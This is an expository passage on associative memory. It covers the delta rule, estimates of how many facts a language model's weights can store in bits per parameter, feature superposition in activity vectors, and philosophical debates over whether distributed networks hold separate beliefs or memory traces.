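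A low recall score is therefore weak evidence of a full memory. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) describes a way to tell an overloaded memory from a failure of training. When a memory is overloaded, accuracy declines gradually as the number of pairs grows. In one of the paper's tests, however, models scored at chance for every text length, although their state could hold eight times as many pairs as the task needed. The paper attributes this to training that gave feedback on only one token at the end of each sequence. Chance differences in training also affected the results in Zhang's *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026). To recall 16 pairs with 90% accuracy, a gated form of linear attention needed a state dimension that ranged from 16 to 64 across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Softmax attention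 averaged at least 99.9% in every setting.

With the same amount of memory, the superposed store can do better than the list. When Schlag and colleagues compared language models on Wikipedia text, a linear-attention model with a state of 0.13 million numbers reached a perplexity of 27.8, while a softmax model limited to a list of the same size reached 65.7. The softmax model needed 2.1 million numbers, 16 times as many, to beat the linear model with a perplexity of 26.4.

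### Replacing one pair

A softmax head never changes a stored pair, so if a key comes up again with a new target, the list gets another row. Plain linear attention adds the new target to the old one, so the key returns a mixture of both. In a test by Schlag and colleagues where keys changed their targets partway through, a memory that only added pairs failed.

They replaced it with the delta rule, which DeltaNet uses. Before writing a pair, the layer reads what the matrix currently returns for the key, then stores only the new target minus that result. Suppose the matrix holds Paris and Cairo, with each grid divided by 4 so that the two keys return France and Egypt exactly. Lima's key then returns half of France plus half of Egypt, or (1, −1, 0, 0). Peru is (1, 1, −1, −1), so the rule at full strength stores Lima's key with the difference, (0, 2, −1, −1).

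Lima now returns Peru exactly, but Paris returns (1, 0, 0.5, −1.5), which scores 3 for France and 2 for Peru. With plain addition the scores would have been 4 and 2. The delta rule favours recent pairs over older ones. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured the same bias when their models copied random tokens. The variants with a delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while the ratio for plain linear attention was 0.88.

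The rule also makes a pair harder to remove. Subtracting the grid for Lima and Peru no longer restores the earlier matrix, because the layer added a different grid. Undoing the change requires the difference vector, which depends on everything the matrix held when the layer stored the pair.

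## Estimating how many facts a language model's weights can hold

Attention builds its list of keys and targets anew for each text, and linear attention does the same with its matrix. So when a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the prompt contains nothing else about France, the answer has to come from the weights, which were fixed in training. We can estimate how many such facts the weights can hold by treating part of the model as an associative memory and applying the limits for random pairs. To do that, we have to decide which weights are the memory and which vectors are its keys and targets.

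### A transformer layer as a memory for facts

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get m numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get d numbers again.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a single layer can hold nearly as many facts as it has parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. In their task, a fact consists of a subject such as France, a relation such as "capital", and an answer. The prompt hides the subject and the relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model has to output the answer. Every token has a fixed random vector. They found two places where the layer can keep the facts:

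- In the MLP. Attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors. The sum of France and "capital" is the key, and the MLP maps it to Paris.
- In attention alone. One set of matrices maps France to the sum of all the answers about France, say Paris and the euro, and maps "capital" to the sum of all capitals, say Paris, Cairo and Lima. When the layer adds the two results, Paris has a weight of 2 and every other answer has a weight of 1.

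The second design stores Paris with France and Paris with "capital", but never the combination of all three. The model recovers the fact when the prompt contains both France and "capital".

No design can hold many more facts per bit. If each of N questions has M possible answers, there are M^N possible sets of facts. A memory of B bits can distinguish only 2^B of them, so B must be at least N log₂ M. Parameters are a less reliable unit than bits, because a sufficiently precise parameter can hold many bits. Nichani and colleagues mention networks that memorise N labels with only about √N parameters, but each parameter needs about √N bits.

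In experiments, the largest set of facts that a one-layer transformer could learn with 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. This held for models of many shapes, and more attention weights could make up for a smaller MLP, or the reverse. According to *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), ordinary training by gradient descent also reaches this scaling in some settings.

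Ignoring logarithmic factors can hide large differences, though. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built fact-storing MLPs that needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction of Nichani and colleagues for the same number of facts. They treat the first half of the MLP as turning a key into m numbers, called features, and the second half as a linear associative memory that stores targets against those features by the outer-product rule. They also proved that any MLP is equivalent to such a memory on its own stored examples, after correcting for correlations between the features. In their best case, the number of parameters has to grow as F ln F for F facts, the same scaling as the limit for a single matrix.

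### From a matrix to a number of facts

The procedure has five steps. The example uses one matrix with d = 4,096, a common width for models with seven or eight billion parameters.

1. Choose the weights that count as the store. Here they are the 16.8 million weights of the matrix. We could also choose a whole MLP, or every parameter in the model.
2. Identify the keys and targets. The key is the vector that reaches the matrix at the last token of the question, after attention has brought the subject and relation together. The target is the vector of the answer.
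3. Pick a criterion. A model that always outputs its most probable token needs top-1 retrieval, and we can require it for every key.
4. Compute the limit. The threshold d² = 2n ln n gives about 630,000 random pairs.
5. Compare the result with a measurement that uses the same store, the same criterion and the same unit.

Each answer identifies one of 630,000 targets, which takes 19.3 bits. The matrix therefore holds about 12 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, while its weights occupy 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format.

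The estimate depends heavily on the storage rule, the finite-size correction and the retrieval criterion. The outer-product rule, which Nichani and colleagues obtained from a single step of gradient descent, stores only about 174,000 pairs. The finite-size correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture raises the maximum to about 860,000. If the correct target only has to score above the average of its strongest 1% of competitors, the limit is about 2.1 million pairs, but this criterion only guarantees that the target is among the top 21,000 candidates.

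The limit also treats the vectors as given. The 630,000 target vectors contain 2.6 billion numbers, about 150 times as many as the matrix has weights. A language model has no table with a vector for every person and place it can name. Many names consist of several tokens, so earlier layers have to build vectors for them, using weights that the estimate leaves out.

### Bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports the best-known measurement, from models trained on invented biographies. Each person had a name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information, and choosing 10 million names out of 160 million possible names adds about 4 bits per person. Ten million biographies therefore contain about 516 million bits.

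To estimate how much of this a model had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li looked only at its errors on tokens that carry a name or a value, and proved a formula for the minimum number of bits a model with those errors must hold. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. A model with one parameter for every 1.8 bits of information in its dataset could learn the dataset almost perfectly, so 10 million biographies would take about 290 million parameters. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they had learned more than the wording of the biographies.

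Removing every MLP did not reduce storage at 1,000 exposures, which fits the attention-only design of Nichani and colleagues. At 100 exposures, removing them reduced storage by a factor of more than 1.5.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives a token the probability p, a compression program can use the model to encode that token in −log₂ p bits. So if a sequence takes 100 bits to encode after training, the model holds the other 604. They added up the bits held over the whole dataset, repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets, and took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.9 million parameters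 reached 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, since training doesn't always find the best weights. Two later papers used the same approach and got lower values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied it to another family of small transformers, trained to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a finished model whose own weights stay fixed.

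| Experiment | What the models learned | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Biographies | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Biographies | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, weights rounded to 4 bits after training | Biographies | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | Random sequences | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit weights | Random sequences | 3.8 |
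| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters | Random sequences | 2.0 |

The amount of training affects all these figures. In the adapter experiments, a model with half a billion parameters gave a reading of zero with the largest dataset. Training had reduced the code length of random sequences in general from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the method counted only sequences below 704 bits, and no training sequence reached that level. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that transformers that had already memorised random sequences needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones, and that large models eventually needed only one.

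Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. As the dataset grew, memorisation of individual samples rose until the model reached its capacity, then fell as the model began to learn patterns that many samples share. Models trained on very small datasets reproduced the rest of every training sample from a 32-token prompt. With large datasets, they reproduced training samples no more often than text they had never seen.

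### Facts against parameters

The experiments above suggest that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), attributing the earlier results to short training and limited tuning. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise each of 11 sets of random facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920 facts. They tuned each model extensively and presented each fact up to 40,000 times. The required width d grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, and a statistical test rejected the alternatives, including a power law. The layer has about 12d² weights, so the number of weights required grew only as the square of that logarithm.

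This can't mean that a weight holds more and more bits without limit, because random facts can't be compressed and N of them still take about N log₂ M bits. The rest of the information must be in the entity vectors, which Basareh and colleagues trained and Nichani and colleagues kept fixed. The number of these vectors grew with the number of facts, and if we count them, the total number of parameters grew slightly faster than the number of facts. The experiment shows that a small layer can read a very large table of learned vectors. It does not support the conclusion of Basareh and colleagues that language models may hold far more knowledge than earlier measurements suggested, unless the extra knowledge is in the table.

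### Why these figures are not 0.72 bits per weight

A linear memory at its top-1 limit holds 0.72 bits per weight, and trained models in the table hold up to 3.8 bits per parameter. The two numbers measure different things, so the higher one doesn't show that trained models exceed the limit.

The 0.72 bits cover only which target belongs to which key. The key and target vectors are supplied and not counted. In the biography experiments, the bit count includes the names, and the parameter count includes the token vectors and every other weight in the model. In the experiments with random sequences, a model has to predict 64 tokens in a row, each from the tokens before it.

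The criteria differ as well. Top-1 retrieval counts a correct answer in second place as a failure, whereas code length gives partial credit for any prediction better than chance. A single matrix also holds more information under a looser criterion, with an earlier table showing 1.0 to 1.5 bits per weight if the correct target only has to be near the top of the list.

Finally, 0.72 is a mathematical limit for a linear map between fixed random vectors as d grows large. The trained models have nonlinear layers, learned vectors and ordinary sizes. The proper test of the limit uses one matrix and fixed random vectors, and the simulations by Barnfield and colleagues and by Giorlandino and colleagues are consistent with it.

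A 16-bit weight could in principle hold 16 bits, more than either figure, but trained models don't use most of that precision. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, and doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity of Morris and colleagues' models by only about 0.3 bits per weight.

Even so, the estimates differ widely for a whole model. For seven billion parameters, 0.72 bits per parameter gives 5 billion bits, Allen-Zhu and Li's ratio gives 14 billion, and Morris and colleagues' ratio gives about 25 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

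### Recall in released models

Nobody controls how often each fact appears in a released model's training data, or knows how many facts that data contains. Studies of released models therefore measure what share of a set of facts the models recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic databases, and contradictions lowered the score.

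For 16 models whose sizes were public, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, Smith and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to

α log P + β log S + γ,

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of published works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The curve explained 60% of the variation in the scores, and between 74% and 94% within a single family of models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reference, a tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. A model ten times as large thus makes up, very roughly, for a topic several hundred times as rare.

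Smith and colleagues motivate the formula by treating recall as a signal that must stand out from cross-talk. Frequent facts have a stronger signal and larger models have a lower noise floor, so recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise. They note that the data fit this account but don't rule out others. A larger literature on a topic repeats some facts more often but also contains more facts, so the number of works reflects both effects. The models also selected which references to list, presumably those they were most confident in, so the scores overstate how much of a topic they could recall.

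*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reverses the calculation to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Storing a given number of bits takes a minimum number of weights, so a model that recalls more obscure facts must be larger. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Part of this fit comes from the choice of questions, because Li discarded any that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The estimate for a single model can still be three times too high or too low.

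Mixture-of-experts models use only some groups of their weights for each token. Li found that their total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number active at one time, explaining 67% of its variation rather than 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in their controlled setting, where an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size that used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. The store in the first step of the procedure should therefore include the inactive weights.

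### Where the assumptions fail

The estimate of 630,000 pairs assumes random vectors, a single key and a separate target for each fact, equally frequent facts, and one layer. None of these assumptions holds in a trained model. Some make the estimate too high and others make it too low.

The limit still holds when coordinates are correlated, but clusters of similar keys lower the estimate. In the formula of Garcia and colleagues, crowding among the keys and among the targets multiplies the cross-talk. If crowding doubles the cross-talk, the number of facts times its logarithm has to fall by a factor of four to keep the same margin.

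Training can also arrange the vectors to help retrieval, which raises the estimate. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that trained models tend to position items according to how they are related, even when a plain lookup of each pair would fit the data equally well. Structure in the facts helps for the same reason. Basareh and colleagues found that models memorised more facts when some of them followed from others, for example because a relation was symmetric. A model can then answer questions about more facts than its weights have to record.

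A fact in a real model has many keys, because people can ask for it in many ways. If each fact needed five separate pairs, one for each phrasing, the matrix would hold only 126,000 facts. Trained models seem to avoid most of this loss of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored as much when each biography appeared in many wordings, and sometimes slightly more, because they didn't use capacity to memorise particular sentences.

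Noisy keys reduce capacity in a way that is harder to avoid. Garcia and colleagues inserted a fact-storing MLP behind an attention layer and gradually enlarged the MLP. The MLP alone got every fact right as soon as the correct target scored slightly higher than its competitors, but the whole model became accurate only at larger MLP sizes, when the correct target won by a clear margin. Attention never isolates the subject perfectly, so the margin has to be large enough to outweigh the remaining noise. According to their bound, requiring half of the largest possible margin cuts F log F to a quarter, where F is the number of facts.

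The estimate is much lower when facts share targets. Suppose the matrix stores only which of 200 countries each city belongs to. Each country's score then depends on the matrix only through one row of 4,096 numbers, so the 200 countries use 819,200 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At half a nat per number, the matrix can hold about 77,000 cities, an eighth of the original figure. Nichani and colleagues point out that with only a handful of possible answers, the limit for a linear memory drops to the order of d.

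When some facts come up more often than others, a model holds fewer different facts but can answer a larger share of questions. Suppose people ask about ten million facts, each with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its popularity rank. A model that holds only the 630,000 most popular facts then answers 83% of questions. Nichani and colleagues proved that a memory too small for all its facts does about as well as possible by keeping the most frequent ones.

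A language model's weights hold fewer bits about facts that are rare in training, and other text competing for the same weights reduces this further. When seven-eighths of the training tokens carried no useful knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less of the useful part at 100 exposures and 1.3 times less at 1,000 exposures. Starting the useful texts with a special token, much as a web address identifies a reliable site, cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

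Adding layers raises the total because each layer brings new weights, but the increase may not be proportional. Depth made no difference to bits per parameter in Allen-Zhu and Li's larger models. But in the models of Basareh and colleagues, which were only eight numbers wide, the largest memorisable dataset grew more slowly than the number of layers. Real models also need their weights for grammar, reasoning and other tasks, so even the lower measured ratios may overstate how many facts they hold.

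### How many features fit in an activity vector

People often confuse the capacity of a language model's weights with the capacity of the vector that passes through the network. Interpretability researchers describe this vector as a superposition of features, which are properties of the text such as being a question or being about dogs. Each feature has a direction in d-dimensional space, and the vector is the sum of the directions of the features present.

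Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which the vector is such a sum, from linear recovery, in which each feature also has a fixed probe vector whose dot product with the activity gives the feature's value with an error below some ε. They proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, d must be at least of the order of (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k) to allow both, and that a d of the order of k² ln m is enough. If any decoding method is allowed, including slow nonlinear ones, a d of the order of k ln(m/k) is enough.

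The k² comes from requiring success for every possible combination of features. With random directions as both features and probes, each active feature disturbs the reading of every other one by their overlap. In the worst case k disturbances all have the same sign, so no overlap may exceed ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions is about √(4 ln m/d). For d = 4,096 and an error of at most one half, this gives:

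| Features active at once | Number of features with a direction of their own |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |

With six active features, random directions do worse than 4,096 perpendicular ones, which never interfere with each other. If we only require success on typical combinations of features, the interference mostly cancels, and about 37 of a million features can be active at once.

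Choosing the directions more cleverly can't raise the capacity much. Garg and colleagues proved that in any arrangement with too few dimensions, some probe picks up strong interference from many features at once. This is true even though, as they point out, two features can have very similar directions if the probe for each is nearly at right angles to the other's direction. Adding a threshold to each probe, like a neuron's, doesn't help much either.

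A vector with nine million features holds far less information than a matrix with 630,000 pairs, because nine million is the number of features that could be present, like the number of candidates for a holographic trace. If four of them are present, and each is simply on or off, the vector carries about 88 bits, while the matrix holds about 12 million. Reading the features also takes weights, since each probe has 4,096 entries. Nine million separate probes would need 36 billion weights, several times as many as an entire model of this width usually has.

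## The case that superposed weights contain no separate items, and the replies

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that a network can return every item correctly and still contain nothing that corresponds to any single item. They concluded that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then beliefs, as people ordinarily think of them, do not exist. They took no side on whether memory does work that way, and they expected some readers to reject the networks as models of memory on the grounds that people obviously have beliefs.

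The claim covers networks that spread each piece of information over many weights, have hidden units with no nameable meaning, and are meant as theories of the mind rather than of the underlying nerve tissue. It does not cover networks with one hidden unit per item, such as the dense memories that keep a list of patterns.

### What common sense expects of a belief

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. According to Ramsey and colleagues, this practice commits us to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and actions.

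To show that we treat beliefs as discrete, Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The story makes sense to us, even though nobody could hold that belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators.

In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. He could have used either belief or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which he used, so a belief he has held for years may have played no part in causing the inference.

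Older models of memory fit these expectations. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the others, and a search can finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false. Each proposition was a string of ones and zeros, eight digits for the subject and eight for the property. "Dogs have fur", for instance, was 11000011 00001111. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network, called Network A, has 73 adjustable numbers, of which 68 are weights and five are biases, constants that units add to their inputs.

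They then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the added proposition would be a new, identifiable node. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the added proposition.

Every judgement Network A makes involves many of its weights, biases and hidden units, and each helps to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that "it simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role. Clouseau's question about the hotel and the train would have no answer in such a memory.

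They also argue that the belief that dogs have fur would no longer be a natural kind. Any number of networks, each trained on a slightly different set of propositions, could store it, and a theory of networks could not describe anything they had in common. Psychological laws about everyone who believes that dogs have fur would then have no basis.

Network A could also judge propositions outside its training set. It had learned that dogs have legs and that cats have fur, paws and fleas, and it correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues offered this as a reply to critics who said such networks can't generalise. But this ability also makes it harder to say what the network has stored, because its outputs look the same for propositions it was taught and for those it wasn't.

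The input codes suggest how this could happen. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs contain four or six ones, those for scales, fins and gills contain two, and the code for eggs contains three. A proposition's total is the number of ones in the property's code, plus ten if the subject is fish. Each of the 17 propositions is true exactly when its total lies between 3.5 and 13.5. The same rule accepts "Cats have legs", with a total of 4, and rejects "Cats have scales", with a total of 2.

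Two hidden units are enough to apply this rule, one that turns on when the total is too low and one that turns on when it is too high. (Without hidden units, a network could only add a score for the subject to a score for the property and compare the sum with one threshold. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" would have to be above the threshold, and "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" below it, but both pairs have the same combined score.) Network A may or may not have learned anything so simple, but a network that used this rule would classify all 17 propositions correctly without any part that was about dogs and fur.

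### Where else the beliefs might be

Critics proposed three places where the separate beliefs might be after all.

One suggestion was that the network has a discrete code that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out such a code in their networks and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics needed to show that one was likely.

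This concession is important because it makes the argument depend on what researchers find when they examine trained networks. The differences between Networks A and B look haphazard when we compare the weights one by one, but the word processor's scattered addresses would look haphazard too.

Other critics identified a belief with the pattern of activity that its proposition produces in the network. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every proposition has its own such pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. But a pattern exists only while the network handles its input, and the network can have only one pattern at a time.

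Rival theories may not meet this reply's requirement either. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that theories on which the mind manipulates sentence-like symbols don't have enough symbols for everything a person believes. Their defenders therefore say that the mind stores a core of beliefs explicitly and is merely disposed to produce the rest. The belief that cats have legs could easily be one of the rest.

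The remaining suggestion was that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern, in the way that a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. The disposition to respond to one proposition depends on the same weights as the disposition to respond to another, so they saw no way to say that the train belief helped cause an inference while the hotel belief did not.

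### Shared weights, separate effects

That answer assumes that items that share weights must be active together. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a small network as a counterexample. By Egan's account, one can add or delete a single representation in this distributed network, although it has no place of its own.

The matrix that stored Paris with France and Cairo with Egypt shows how shared weights can have separate effects. Both pairs contributed to every nonzero weight, but the Paris key would return the same vector even if the matrix had never stored the Cairo pair, because the two keys are at right angles.

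Ramsey replied to Forster and Saidel that no feature of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. One could say something similar about the matrix, because in coordinates that run along its keys, each pair has its own column and the store looks like a list. So the disagreement is partly about whether "distributed" refers to the numbers as the network holds them or to what remains spread out in every choice of coordinates. On natural kinds, Ramsey was more inclined to agree with the critics and revised the original argument.

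Egan finds the gap in an earlier step, where Ramsey and colleagues move from the claim that no discrete part of the network represents a proposition to the claim that the representation has no causal role. This follows only if a representation must be a discrete part to have effects, and they give no argument for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single thing with a definite effect, although the complex of molecules that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be discrete in folk psychology but not in a theory of networks.

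The rule with the totals supports Egan up to a point, because we can make a network that uses it lose exactly one proposition. We subtract 1 from the total whenever the subject is dogs, and count the third and fourth digits of the property's code as 1.5 each instead of 1. "Dogs have fur" falls from 4 to 3, which is below the range, so the network rejects it. "Dogs have paws" loses 1 and gains 1, so it stays at 4. The other 15 propositions also keep their answers. The change affects only three of the 16 input weights of each hidden unit.

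But none of those three weights belongs to the lost proposition. Two of them apply to digits that are zero in the code for fur, and the third affects every proposition about dogs. Ramsey and colleagues could reply that we have changed one answer without taking anything out. The change also differs from Henry's forgetting, because the network now classifies "dogs have fur" as false, while Henry has no idea where the keys are. "Removing an item" can mean changing the store so that only one answer is different, or it can mean taking out a part. Egan needs only the first, weaker sense, because on that view folk psychology includes no claims about parts.

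(Egan also thinks that beliefs are less independent than Henry's story suggests. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something, and that is a different belief.)

### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to show that individual beliefs can cause actions even if they are not discrete states. Stich reports and criticises the proposal in *Do True Believers Exist?*. According to Clark, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without that belief. If I see a car crash and dial the emergency number, my belief about the crash was a cause, because I would not have dialled without it. My belief that cats have fur was not, because I would have dialled anyway. We can apply this test to a network whose storage is, in Clark's phrase, "inextricably mushy", because we need only compare what the network does with and without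 the belief.

Stich objected that the test fails when more than one belief would have been enough. Suppose that Clouseau reasoned from the train belief and never thought about the hotel. Without the train belief, the hotel belief might have come to mind and led to the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the train belief then wasn't a cause, even though it was the only belief he reasoned from. Cases like this are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

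With a list, we can check which row the system read, even when two rows each lead to the same answer and deleting one would not change the output. Examining the process this way helps less with superposed weights. We could ask whether the hidden units' activity, and not just the conclusion, would have been different without the train belief. But in a network like A, removing almost any item would change that activity a little, so this test would count nearly every item as a cause. Cross-talk between overlapping keys creates the same problem in a matrix. Clark's approach can still work if causal activity comes in degrees, with the crash contributing a great deal and the cats almost nothing, but folk psychology as Ramsey and colleagues describe it treats a belief as either causally active or not.

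By this time Stich doubted eliminativism, the larger conclusion that there are no beliefs. To infer it from folk psychology's many false claims about beliefs, one needs a theory of what a word refers to when the theory behind it is badly wrong. Stich had come to think that no such theory was correct, and that eliminativism was therefore probably neither true nor false. The claim that the networks contain no separate items doesn't depend on this inference.

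### Traces of past events

Philosophers of memory have a similar disagreement about which event a memory comes from. The standard view has been the causal theory that Martin and Deutscher published in 1966. Under this theory, you remember an event only if you represent it correctly and do so because of a state that your own experience of the event produced in you.

Their main example shows why they wanted such a state. Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first, which Gray then describes to him. Later Kent forgets that this conversation took place and seems to remember the first accident. His account is accurate, and the accident caused it by way of Gray, but most people would say that Kent isn't remembering. He lacks a memory trace, a state left by the accident itself that lasted until he recalled it.

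Many philosophers and psychologists now think that traces are distributed, with the traces of different events superposed in the same connections. Robins (2016), in *Representing the past*, argues that this is incompatible with the causal theory. Suppose you go to a birthday party at a restaurant, with wine. The network strengthens its connections between party, birthday, wine and restaurant. Then you drink wine at a gallery opening and have a work dinner in a restaurant, and the same connections change again. You may still recall the party correctly, but nothing in the network shows whether the wine you recall comes from the party or the gallery opening. To separate remembering from relearning, the causal theory must distinguish traces by when you acquired them, and distributed traces don't allow this. The units in Robins's example have fixed meanings, unlike the hidden units of Network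 A, so the difficulty comes from superposition and not from unreadable units.

If Kent's experience and Gray's report store the same pair of vectors, the outer-product rule adds the same grid of numbers to the matrix twice. Nothing in the resulting weights distinguishes what came from Kent's experience from what came from Gray's report, and storing a single event at double strength would have produced identical weights. The weights also don't record the order of storage, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Storing the date with the item wouldn't identify its source, since Gray could have told Kent the date too.

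Still, Kent's experience did add its grid, and the matrix would be different if it hadn't. Sutton and O'Brien (2023), in *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, make use of this kind of causal link. They hold that distributed traces have content and are compatible with the causal theory. If a conflict remains, they would rather relax the theory, so that remembering requires some causal connection with the event and a suitable match in content, but the connection need not be unique and distinguishable. This makes it harder to say what is wrong with Kent's case, because the accident is connected with his account through Gray. A defender could require the connection to run through Kent's own memory, but Kent would meet that condition too if a faint remnant of the original experience is still in the weights.

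Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, accepts Robins's point about distributed traces and looks for a causal theory compatible with it. Langland-Hassan calls a trace "monogamous" if it comes from one event and lets you remember only that event, and "promiscuous" if several events shaped it and it helps you remember several. Monogamous traces are like recordings that the mind replays on a screen, while promiscuous traces are like stage props, such as a kitchen set that a theatre company reuses for every kitchen scene.

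The argument for props starts from an everyday experience. Langland-Hassan cooked saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers doing it. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and can no longer remember the first time, although he can picture it perfectly well. Repetition seems to have erased the single event while improving the general picture. If each event had left its own recording, this would be hard to explain:

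- If later occasions erased earlier recordings, someone who had watched *The Godfather* fifteen times would know it no better than after one viewing.
- If all the recordings survived but were too similar to tell apart, the brain would be going to the trouble of storing new ones only to make the old ones useless.

A set of props that improves with use explains both the loss and the gain. The Hopfield network that received 50 noisy copies of each archetype behaved similarly, returning the archetype and none of the copies. The similarity doesn't show that human memory is superposed, because a system with separate records could also average them at recall, and Langland-Hassan notes that some researchers still find evidence for monogamous traces.

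In Langland-Hassan's own theory, remembering is more like drawing an inference than playing a recording. It combines shared traces with other information and cues, so what you recall can depend on the event through the process as a whole. Kourken Michaelian goes further and drops the causal requirement. He holds that you remember an event if a reliable system for imagining your past represents it accurately, so relearning counts as remembering. Langland-Hassan objects that this makes remembering too easy. A runner who finds in an exercise log that he went running 459 days ago could use his general picture of tying his shoes to "remember" tying them that day.

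Others keep a separate causal path for each event but deny that the trace along it has any content. De Brigard (2025), in *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, describes the debate as one between causalists, who need a trace that preserves content, and simulationists such as Michaelian, whose theory makes traces unnecessary. Sutton and O'Brien, and also Langland-Hassan, fall between the two, because they hold that traces have content but that a trace doesn't belong to a single event.

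### Four standards of separateness

Writers in these disputes often use the same words for four different requirements, and an item can meet one without meeting the others.

*Separate retrieval* means that each item counted in a capacity figure can be retrieved individually. Everyone in the debate assumes that superposed items can be retrieved this way. Ramsey and colleagues say that Network A has stored information about its 16 propositions, because it judges each one correctly, but they do not think this is enough to make the propositions separate.

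*Separate removal* means that one item can be removed while the rest stay as they were. Ramsey and colleagues require it and use Henry's keys as their example. Their discussion of the word processor shows that whoever removes an item may use outside knowledge of the system, so the item doesn't have to be visible in the stored numbers. Forster and Saidel tried to meet this standard with a distributed network. Egan, with the reservation about related beliefs, accepts it as a requirement on beliefs but not on the structures that realise them.

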